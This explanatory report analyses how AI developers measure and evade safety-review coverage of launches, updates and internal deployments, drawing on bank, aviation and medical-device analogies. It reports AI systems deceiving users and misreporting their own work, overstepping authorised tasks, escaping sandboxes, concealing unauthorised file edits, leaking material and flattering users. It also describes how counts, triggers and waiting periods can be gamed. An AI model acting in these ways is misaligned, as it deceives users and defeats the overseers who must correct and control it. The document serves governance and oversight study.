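Only the company can currently supply this data, and outsiders with legal powers have struggled to get comparable data. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about, even when subpoenaed. The accusation concerns incidents rather than reviews, and no court has ruled on it, but a company that withheld a list of incidents could also withhold a list of launches.

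An honest company can also undercount its launches. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Launches can go unnoticed in more ordinary ways, such as when a research team lends an unreleased checkpoint to colleagues for everyday coding and nobody logs it. The company's statistics will then omit that internal deployment.

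Outside assessors could compile their own list of launches and compare it with the company's. ITPro reports that OpenAI has promised its four new independent evaluators access to checkpoints, monitoring systems and technical documentation where their work requires it. That access would make the comparison possible, but none of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, includes it. OpenAI employees can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. An employee who learned this way that a launch had no recommendation would have found a gap in coverage.

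### One quarter at an imaginary company

Suppose that in one quarter a company reviews both of its flagship launches, three of its six model updates, one of its four internal deployments and six of its 30 changes to prompts or tools. It released one of the flagships with a review condition still open, and it signed the reviews of one update and the internal deployment after people already had access. The strict count leaves out these three launches.

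| Launches | Number | Reviewed | Coverage, adding each row to those above | Reviewed, strict count | Strict coverage, adding each row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship launches | 2 | 2 | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Model updates | 6 | 3 | 63% | 2 | 38% |
| Internal deployments | 4 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| Prompt or tool changes | 30 | 6 | 29% | 6 | 21% |

Every percentage in the table is correct, so the company could truthfully report that it reviewed 100% of its flagship launches even though it properly reviewed 21% of all its launches. If it ruled that only the 12 launches it had reviewed were in scope, it could report 100% for the whole quarter.

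Batching would also raise the company's coverage without any more reviewing. Suppose it ships the 30 prompt and tool changes as ten batches of three, with the six reviewed changes in six different batches, and counts a batch as reviewed if anybody reviewed any part of it. Overall coverage would then rise from 29% to 55%.

The broadest figure is also flawed, because it counts a reworded greeting the same as a new model. Of the 30 launches that were not reviewed, 24 were prompt or tool changes, and many of those may have been trivial. Reviewing the three missing updates and three missing internal deployments would raise overall coverage only to 43%, while reviewing the 24 small changes instead would raise it to 86%. Managers with a target for the overall figure would therefore have an incentive to start with the small changes. A company should publish the rows separately and avoid setting a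 target for the total.

Reporting flagship launches in a separate row, however, leaves few launches to count. With two flagship launches a quarter, coverage can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one late sign-off lowers it by 50 percentage points. For flagships, it makes more sense to list each launch with the dates of its review and first access than to calculate a percentage.

### Refusals and overrides

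A company can review every launch and approve them all unchanged. To tell whether its reviews have any effect, one needs to know how often they delay, change or stop a launch.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is the clearest public example of a stopped launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet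 the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

Jain also said that models can become lazy when a task gets difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh making the model more persistent against keeping it from taking unauthorised action. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in some areas, so the refusal left the company without those improvements shortly before its developer conference.

Neither account identifies who made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended it, leadership may have decided on its own, or Jain's team may have reached that conclusion before any formal review. The faults also don't fit neatly into the Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A Preparedness review could still have covered them in the Safeguards Report, because OpenAI lists consistent obedience to instructions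 among the claims that can support such a report. But if OpenAI found the faults in ordinary product testing, a count of Preparedness reviews would leave out one of the company's most consequential safety decisions of the year.

The coverage formula leaves out the launch decision in any case. GPT-6.1 Astra never launched, so it is in neither the numerator nor the denominator. The count should therefore start from proposed launches. If the imaginary company had also reviewed a third flagship and refused to release it, its coverage of launches would still be 29%, but it could report 13 reviews, one of which stopped a launch.

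A refusal is more informative when the company publishes how the next version did on the tests the earlier one failed. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers trying to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 0.2% of the time against the safeguards in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. That is a large improvement, but it concerns a different weakness and has no bearing on whether the newer model stays within its permissions.

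Delays are harder to attribute to reviews than refusals are. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its safety testing of GPT-6 Astra, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, after internal evaluations could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. These changes appear to have resulted from the review. But OpenAI had also paused some of the model's training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face breach, and it strengthened its protections against cyber abuse before the release. A company that wanted a high rate of changed launches could credit all of these measures to its reviewers. To prevent that, the company would have to record the planned date and safeguards before the review began, and then who asked for each change.

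A low rate of changes can mean that reviewers are too lenient, or that staff know what reviewers will demand and do it beforehand. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones. A single quarter may also have too few reviews to show how often reviewers would refuse a launch. If none of the imaginary company's 12 reviews had stopped a launch, the true chance of a refusal could still be as high as 22% per review, at 95% confidence and assuming the reviews are independent.

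Each kind of override needs its own count. Leadership can approve a launch against the advisory group's recommendation, refuse one that the group has cleared, or decide without hearing from the group, and the board can reverse any of these decisions. Approvals against the group's recommendation and decisions made without its input matter most to outsiders. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning internally, so its staff could count overrides. It also promises to publish its reasoning for a deployment decision, but not the group's recommendation, and without that readers cannot see whether leadership overrode the group.

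A record with no overrides is also ambiguous. Leadership may always take good advice, or the group, whose members need reappointment every year, may have learned not to give advice that leadership will reject. Conditions still open at launch are easier to interpret if each has an owner and a due date, because readers can later check whether the company met them. A condition that has lost its due date is a bad sign.

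### Validation coverage in banks

Banks have tracked a similar measure for years. They use models to price loans, estimate losses and flag suspicious payments, and from 2011 US supervisors expected them to validate a model before relying on it. Validators, who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval, check its logic, its data and, where possible, its forecasts against what later happened. If validators found serious faults, supervisors expected the bank to withhold the model, or tightly restrict its use, until staff had fixed them. This rule for open conditions is clearer than any that AI developers have published.

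Supervisors also expected each bank to keep an inventory of its models, which gave coverage a fixed denominator. Banks commonly report the share of models with a current validation, often separately for high-risk and low-risk models. If a bank lists 400 models and 372 have a current validation, its coverage is 93%. An auditor can also test whether the inventory is complete by picking models that staff are using and checking that each is listed. An AI developer's auditor could similarly use access logs to sample the checkpoints that people used last month, then look for a launch record and a signed review for each.

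A completed validation of a bank's model tends to contain more evidence than a completed safety review of a frontier model, even when each counts as one review. A bank's validators can compare the defaults a model predicted with those that occurred, usually within a year or two. Reviewers of a frontier model have no such record of outcomes for catastrophic cyberattacks.

The 2011 guidance is also no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly superseded it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the agencies' approach as risk-based. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes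 the FDIC as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG (2026) interprets the guidance to mean that supervisors will object only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a breach of law. A gap in a bank's validation coverage is therefore a reason for a supervisor to look closer, but is no longer enough for criticism by itself.

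According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance applies to other kinds of AI model but not to generative or agentic AI. It therefore gives banks no standard for validating a frontier model that handles customer complaints. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information about such models and may take further measures.

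## Review of updates to models already in use

Updates are the launches most likely to go without a review. In one quarter, the imaginary company made 36 updates, including changes to prompts and tools, and reviewed nine. No company could run a full review of every update, so companies need a trigger, a rule that determines which updates are big enough to need one.

If the trigger for a review depends on the size of each update, a series of small updates can add up to a large change without triggering one. Suppose a company requires a full review when an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least ten points. Five updates take the score from 40 to 43, 46, 50, 53 and 57. None of them triggers a review, although the model has gained 17 points since its last one.

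The change from each update may also be too small to measure. If a test has 200 tasks and the model solves about half of them, a difference of less than about ten points between two versions could easily be due to chance. Testers would need about 2,450 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point rise. They could therefore compare each version with the one before and accurately report five times in a row that they found no significant change.

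Small risks accumulate across updates. If each minor update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, 30 updates have a 45% chance of introducing at least one. Updates can also interact, so that changes that are harmless on their own produce a harmful model in combination.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this version got through the company's checks.

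The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score answers. This time it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

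OpenAI ran automated tests on updates using fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users and on the model's answers about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (making things up) and deception, but mainly to track progress. It reserved red-teaming and catastrophic-risk tests for potentially frontier models and risky new products. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

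Experts inside the company also spent time talking to the model, a step staff called "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users of the old one. Users seemed to like the new version.

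OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update solely because of the experts' unease, when all the numbers were favourable. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. If people rate flattery highly, the model will learn to flatter, and the flattery will then improve its test results.

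Review coverage would have given no warning, because the update could have counted as reviewed even under a fairly strict definition. Staff tested the model, weighed conflicting evidence and made a decision before release. The number of unresolved objections from testers might have been more informative if OpenAI had recorded vague ones too.

OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the new version of GPT-4o, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI has since cited the episode to the Future of Life Institute as a successful use of its rollback mechanism. The institute asked companies in a survey whether they could restore an earlier model worldwide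 within 12 hours, about half the time the GPT-4o rollback took. OpenAI chose "other" and described its procedures instead.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to block launches over problems such as deception or personality even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had not announced this update beforehand because it expected its effect to be fairly subtle.

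Outsiders could check the announcements, but only OpenAI's records would show whether anyone had approved each update's behaviour. Sixteen months later, OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and overstepping permissions. That was at least consistent with the promise, though the public accounts do not link the refusal to it.

### The 2025 prompt changes to Grok

The GPT-4o update involved new training. A company can also change a model's behaviour in minutes, without retraining it, by editing its system prompt. In 2025, xAI had trouble with such edits to Grok, the chatbot that answers users on Elon Musk's social network X.

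At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic, and Grok began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

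xAI responded by promising additional checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review, and by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The published text allows anyone to see a change, but usually only after it has taken effect. According to Newsday, the instructions that appeared there in May already told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". By 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, was reporting a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Users noticed it and complained, so publication worked as a means of detection.

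Later that day Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI later blamed an update to code outside the language model. According to the company, the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok too likely to echo extremist posts by X users. An evaluation of the model alone would not have covered that code.

The May prompt edit bypassed a review process that xAI says it already had. xAI's published explanation of the July fault does not mention a bypassed review, so the fault may have passed whatever checks existed. A count of completed reviews would miss the May edit, because an employee who bypasses review leaves no entry in the review records. To find such an edit, investigators would have to compare the prompts in use with the approved ones.

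### Triggers for a fresh review

Company frameworks and the main laws all set some condition for reassessing a changed model. In each case, the company decides, at least initially, whether a change meets that condition.

| Document | What calls for a fresh assessment or report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | An update with an unexpectedly significant rise in capability, or a change in deployment that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable |
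| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Release of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed; a Risk Report every three to six months in any case |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| SB 53, California | A new frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one |
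| EU Code of Practice | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks |

OpenAI's trigger for reviewing updates is partly circular. The trigger is an unexpectedly significant rise in capability, which staff can only discover by testing the update, so the rule depends on routine tests that OpenAI runs before deciding whether a review is necessary. Anthropic's wording suits gradual change better because it compares a release with models Anthropic has already analysed rather than with the previous version, though the word "significantly" is still open to wide interpretation.

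Some earlier frameworks set numerical thresholds for reassessing a model. In the 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second threshold because it had no better way to estimate how much these improvements added. In its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. These thresholds were crude, but an outsider who knew the dates could have spotted a missed assessment, whereas it is much harder to show that a company misjudged whether an improvement was "material".

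An update's version number is no substitute for a review. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, a minor revision by its number, was the first model OpenAI rated high-risk for cybersecurity. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 with that release, and OpenAI disputed the accusation.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The bill does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must describe in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Anthropic had earlier used the same phrase when proposing federal legislation that would require developers to update their system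 cards.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and that total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations would therefore come under the law after another 0.2 × 10^26 of fine-tuning. But the total determines only whether the law applies to the model, and a developer need not use it to decide whether a modification is substantial. A prompt edit like those at xAI adds no operations to the total.

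The EU Code lists more specific grounds for updating a model's risk report, including further training, access to new tools, more computing power during use, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the company must finish the new risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market. It must also generally update the reports for its most capable models every six months. METR's example safety framework (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, includes a reassessment of the framework itself at least once a year or after material changes.

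All these rules concentrate on severe harm. OpenAI's May governance framework (OpenAI, 2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If these rules had existed in April 2025, the GPT-4o update that made the chatbot flattering might not have triggered any of them. Flattery might count as manipulation, but OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it did not.

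### Whether companies release the version they tested

A model can also change between its last test and its release. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether the flagship model they released was the same version that went through the final round of safety evaluations. In the Winter 2025 edition, all the published answers were yes. OpenAI added that it had run all the internal evaluations in its system card on the final checkpoint. However, outside evaluators such as METR had done some of their work on earlier checkpoints.

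By the summer of 2026 the answers varied more. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said yes. Google DeepMind said no because of its late fine-tuning of Gemini 3.1 Pro. It chose the option for companies that had described all further changes in their documentation, although the model card had left these out. The company explained that its fuller reports include such details, as the Gemini 3.0 Pro report did, and that it considered 3.0 Pro its last "new" flagship under its safety framework.

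In another answer to the same survey, Google DeepMind directed readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card for the tests on "our last release of a new model". It therefore classed 3.1 Pro as new in one answer but not in the other, though this could be loose wording. The classification seems to have affected the documents more than the testing, because Google DeepMind says it commissioned outside tests of 3.1 Pro for loss of control, cyberattacks and several other risks. Someone counting full framework reports still could not tell whether the one for 3.1 Pro was missing through oversight or because the company had decided it was not needed.

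OpenAI's 2026 answer is unusable. The published table repeats Google DeepMind's comment about Gemini under OpenAI's name, which is almost certainly a printing error.

Even a correct yes applies only to the model as it was on release day. A developer could truthfully answer yes about a model in May, then replace it with a retrained version in June. The question also concerns only the final round of evaluations, so a developer could change a checkpoint after months of testing, run a short final round on the result and still answer yes.

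### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known case of software that changed after engineers had assessed its safety. A system called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for certain steep turns at high speed and limited each movement to 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also removed the requirement for a second kind of reading before the system would activate, so one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly.

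The safety assessment Boeing gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still contained the lower limit. The US transport department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. Boeing maintained that the FAA had considered the final configuration. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false sensor readings activated MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

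Boeing made the change before the aircraft entered service, so this was not an update to a product already in use. But an AI developer could make the same mistake of relying on an assessment of a weaker system than the one people end up using. The danger depended on how far the software could move the tail and what evidence it needed before doing so, so the amount of rewritten code would have been a poor guide. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalents are its permissions and the conditions under which it may act without asking. An update that lets an agent send email or spend money deserves a new review even if its test scores have not changed.

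### CrowdStrike's content updates

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. It used to release two kinds of update in different ways. It tested new versions of the program extensively and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Content files described the suspicious behaviour the program should look for. To respond quickly to new attacks, the company ran automatic checks on these files and then sent them to everyone at once, even customers who had chosen to delay new versions.

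On 19 July 2024 a CrowdStrike update file crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The program expected 21 pieces of data but received only 20. Earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble because none used the 21st, but the July file did, so the program tried to read data that was not there. An automatic checker should have rejected the file but was also faulty. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time airlines, hospitals and banks had lost their systems, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

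CrowdStrike had classified changes by the kind of file involved rather than by the damage a faulty one could do. The earlier files' good record was also misleading, because none of them had triggered the faulty code. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating every prompt change as harmless because the last 50 were. After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing content files in stages and gave customers some control over when to install them.

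### Change-control plans for medical devices

The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with the opposite problem of too many reviews. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that improves whenever engineers retrain it on new data. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change-control plan, along with the device.

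In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what results they must achieve. The manufacturer also assesses the changes' benefits and risks, including their combined effect. Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans, and the plan allows retraining on images from new scanners provided that the program still finds a stated share of strokes. The manufacturer can release a retrained version without returning to the FDA only if it passes this test. A change outside the plan, such as using the program to detect tumours, must go through the ordinary process.

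If a manufacturer has no such plan, the FDA also expects it to compare a changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, not just the previous version. This closes the loophole in the hacking example, where five small steps added up to 17 points.

AI developers could adopt the arrangement used for medical devices, with a review body approving a class of updates in advance, along with the tests each update must pass. One such class might be weekly retraining with no new tools or reward signals. These plans would be harder to write for a general-purpose model, which has many uses, than for a device with one stated purpose, such as a stroke detector. The GPT-4o update could have passed every test in such a plan if none of them measured sycophancy. A plan should therefore exclude kinds of change that its tests have never covered. Developers could report what share of their updates they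 released under a plan, and what share of those underwent all the promised tests.

### Classes, cumulative change and random audits

A company could start by classifying every update under a written rule, before release and on the basis of facts that somebody else could check. Whether an update has a new reward signal is such a fact. Whether its effect will be subtle is a guess, and OpenAI guessed wrong. One possible rule would be:

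| Change | Minimum check before release |
|---|---|
| New training or a new reward signal | Full capability and behaviour tests, compared with the last fully reviewed version |
| New tool, new permission or wider group of users | Review of what the model could now do, with red-teaming of the new access |
| Edit to the system prompt, or to code that supplies the model with text | Approval by a second person and a short behaviour test |
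| Change that does not affect what the model receives or can do | Entry in the log |

The company would publish how many updates fell in each class and how many of them staff moved to a lower class than the rule assigned. It should also check each day that every version running has an approval on file. The Grok edit of 14 May would have appeared as a running prompt without an approval, and an automatic comparison might have found it within minutes.

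The rule needs an emergency exception. OpenAI's first fix for the flattering model was a system prompt change, made late on a Sunday, and testing it for days would have left people with the faulty version for longer. Staff could release such a fix immediately and review it within, say, three working days. The company would report how often it used the exception, because weekly use would probably mean that a team was avoiding review.

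No single number measures how much a model has changed since its last full review. A company could report the days elapsed, the number of updates, any new tools or permissions, and the change in each important test score since that review. Reaching a set limit on any of these would trigger another full review. With a ten-point limit on score changes, the hacking example would have triggered one at the third update, when the score reached 50. The counters should return to zero only when reviewers finish. Otherwise, the company could reset them by scheduling a review it never completes.

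The numbers should describe the version that people are using. A company that keeps several versions in service could report the share of users on versions that are past a limit. Score changes reflect only what the tests measure, so there should also be a limit on days since the last review. That way, a model is reviewed again even when its scores haven't changed.

A random audit tests whether staff classify updates correctly. Someone outside the product team picks some of the updates that staff judged minor, and reviewers give them a full review. The company reports how many turned out to need one. Staff should not know in advance which updates the auditors will pick, or they may take special care with those.

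Small audits reliably find only common mistakes. The imaginary company left 24 prompt or tool changes unreviewed. If three of them deserved a full review, auditing six at random would have a 60% chance of catching at least one, and auditing 12 would have an 89% chance. If six audits found no misjudged changes, the 24 could still include as many as eight, at 95% confidence. A company with few updates should therefore pool its results over several quarters and audit changes to its most widely used products more often.

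These figures rest on the assumption that a full review always detects a harmful update. Auditors who repeated OpenAI's April 2025 tests would have got the same good scores. To detect the problem, they would have needed time to talk to the model and the freedom to report that something felt wrong. The company would also have had to record that report as a finding, even if no test confirmed it.

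## Checks before internal use and during staged release

A developer's staff and agents may use a new model on company systems for months before its public release. Anthropic put the first version of Claude Mythos into internal use on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post by forecasters of AI progress. Counting testing days up to public release would give Mythos a total of at least 120, although the alignment review before wide internal use lasted 24 hours.

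A model in internal use often has more access than a customer would give it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November statement about managing risk, explains that employees can let such a model reach the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that internal use could pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could be too dangerous if someone might steal them.

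AI Futures Notes puts more weight on the risk from models that help with AI research. If a model with the wrong goals helps build its successor, the successor may share those goals, and a test just before public release may come too late. The post tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. By that argument, a long testing window before release could be a bad sign if staff were using the model for research throughout.

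There is little public information on whether outside testers finish before internal use begins. At most four of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey could have given an informative answer, since the others did not reply or had no outside tests. OpenAI answered that outside testing of GPT-5.5 ended after broad internal deployment, which could mean a day or a month later. The dates when staff got access and when outside testing ended would be more useful.

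### OpenAI's reviews and its August pause

OpenAI said in November 2026 that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. An auditor could compare the date of each review with the date the next group got access.

Internal access can be hard to date because it may spread from one researcher to a team and then to the whole company. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* reports that when METR studied Anthropic's internal models, it dated them by when most employees could use them. A company could reconstruct that date from its account permissions, but a few dozen researchers may have been using the model for weeks by then. It would be better to report both the first day the model was used for anything except testing and the day most staff had access.

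A review at the end of the research stage also comes too late to stop a model from escaping during research. On 20 September 2026, a model still in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also still being evaluated.

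OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to cover this earlier stage. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. For now, a count of training runs with this documentation would be a much better measure of how often staff wrote down their reasoning than of whether that reasoning was sound.

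In August, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any workload that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed workloads individually, rather than a model as a whole, before letting them resume. Some training and evaluation of Astra met the new security requirements, but a significant number of workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to upgraded systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first because the pause had delayed it too.

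"A significant number" could mean a tenth of the workloads or nine tenths. OpenAI could have reported how many it paused, how many had resumed, and what share of those had passed an assessment first. That share should be 100%, and a lower figure would mean that some workloads resumed without passing an assessment.

The conditions for ending a pause also matter. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, calls this condition circular because OpenAI had never published the standard. The post does not object to the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewing the decision, but points out that outsiders would learn nothing even if OpenAI followed the process perfectly. It argues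 that companies should publish such criteria before they judge a model against them.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In the model's system card, the company reported that it had set aside 24 hours for staff to check an early version's alignment before opening it to wide internal use. They evidently found nothing serious enough to prevent that use.

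The same system card describes alarming behaviour by early versions. In one test, a simulated user told a version already in internal use to escape from a restricted computer and contact the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another early version edited files without permission and kept the edits out of the project's change history. In a third incident, a model published internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes.

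A one-day review could easily miss such behaviour because it was rare. Anthropic estimated that early versions knowingly did something forbidden and then tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At that rate, a reviewer who examined 10,000 ordinary interactions would have at most a 10% chance of seeing a case, and would need to examine about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

The odds of finding a flaw improve when testers choose situations likely to make a model misbehave, and when more people test. If a flaw takes 40 tester-days to find on average, as in the earlier GPT-4 illustration, one person would find about 2% of such flaws in a day and ten people working independently would find 22%. A day is therefore long enough to catch a model that misbehaves constantly, and that check is worth doing before thousands of employees connect the model to their work. A day is too short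 to support much confidence about rare failures, which may matter most once a model is in constant use.

Anthropic has since pushed back the full internal deployment of another frontier model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This is a bigger step than a one-day review, but smaller groups may still be able to use the model during the delay.

### Waiting periods

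A waiting period sets a minimum time that reviewers cannot shorten, even if they are satisfied sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

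The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then speed up the next round. As announced, it does not require anyone to test the model during the 14 days, or stop employees from using it for ordinary work on company systems on the first day.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a broader rule. A developer would file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. A hash is a short string calculated from the exact weights. The auditor can later confirm that the model in use is the one on file without ever holding the weights. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving many agents or long tasks, take longer to surface.

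*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that a 60-day wait should begin only when the public gets the model. Patel reasons that if a company is unsure whether the public can safely have a model, it should certainly not let that model help train a successor. Brinton would allow companies to use only publicly released models for research. The longest proposed wait is nine months, which annawang attributes to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

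| Proposal or rule | Clock starts | Wait | Use that must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule | End of training | 14 days | Research to improve future models |
| Amodei's proposed law | End of training | 60 to 90 days | Research to improve future models |
| annawang | Filing of the hash | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | All internal use except safety testing |
| Patel | Public release | 60 days | Training a successor |
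| Brinton | No clock | Until public release | Internal research and development |
| AI Futures Project | End of training | 9 months | All AI research and development |

When a waiting period starts at the end of training, its expiry date depends on which stage counts as the end. Suppose pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, ends on 1 March, reinforcement learning on 1 April and final fine-tuning on 10 April. A 14-day wait could then expire on 15 March, 15 April or 24 April. If the company counted from the end of pretraining, it could use the model for research as soon as reinforcement learning ended, and the wait would cause no delay.

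Filing a hash removes that ambiguity, because any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. A developer can still overlap the waits. If it files a new checkpoint every seven days under a 10-day rule, the newest one available to staff will always be 10 to 17 days old. It could also file dozens of checkpoints, choose the best on the eighth day and test it for two days. The auditor would need test records for each hash as well as the filing date, because the length of the wait is a poor measure of how long a checkpoint was tested.

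annawang also tries to stop developers from escaping the rule in small steps. It would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. That is a better comparison than the previous checkpoint, but the developer makes the first judgement of what counts as substantial. It would pay a penalty if it later turned out to be wrong.

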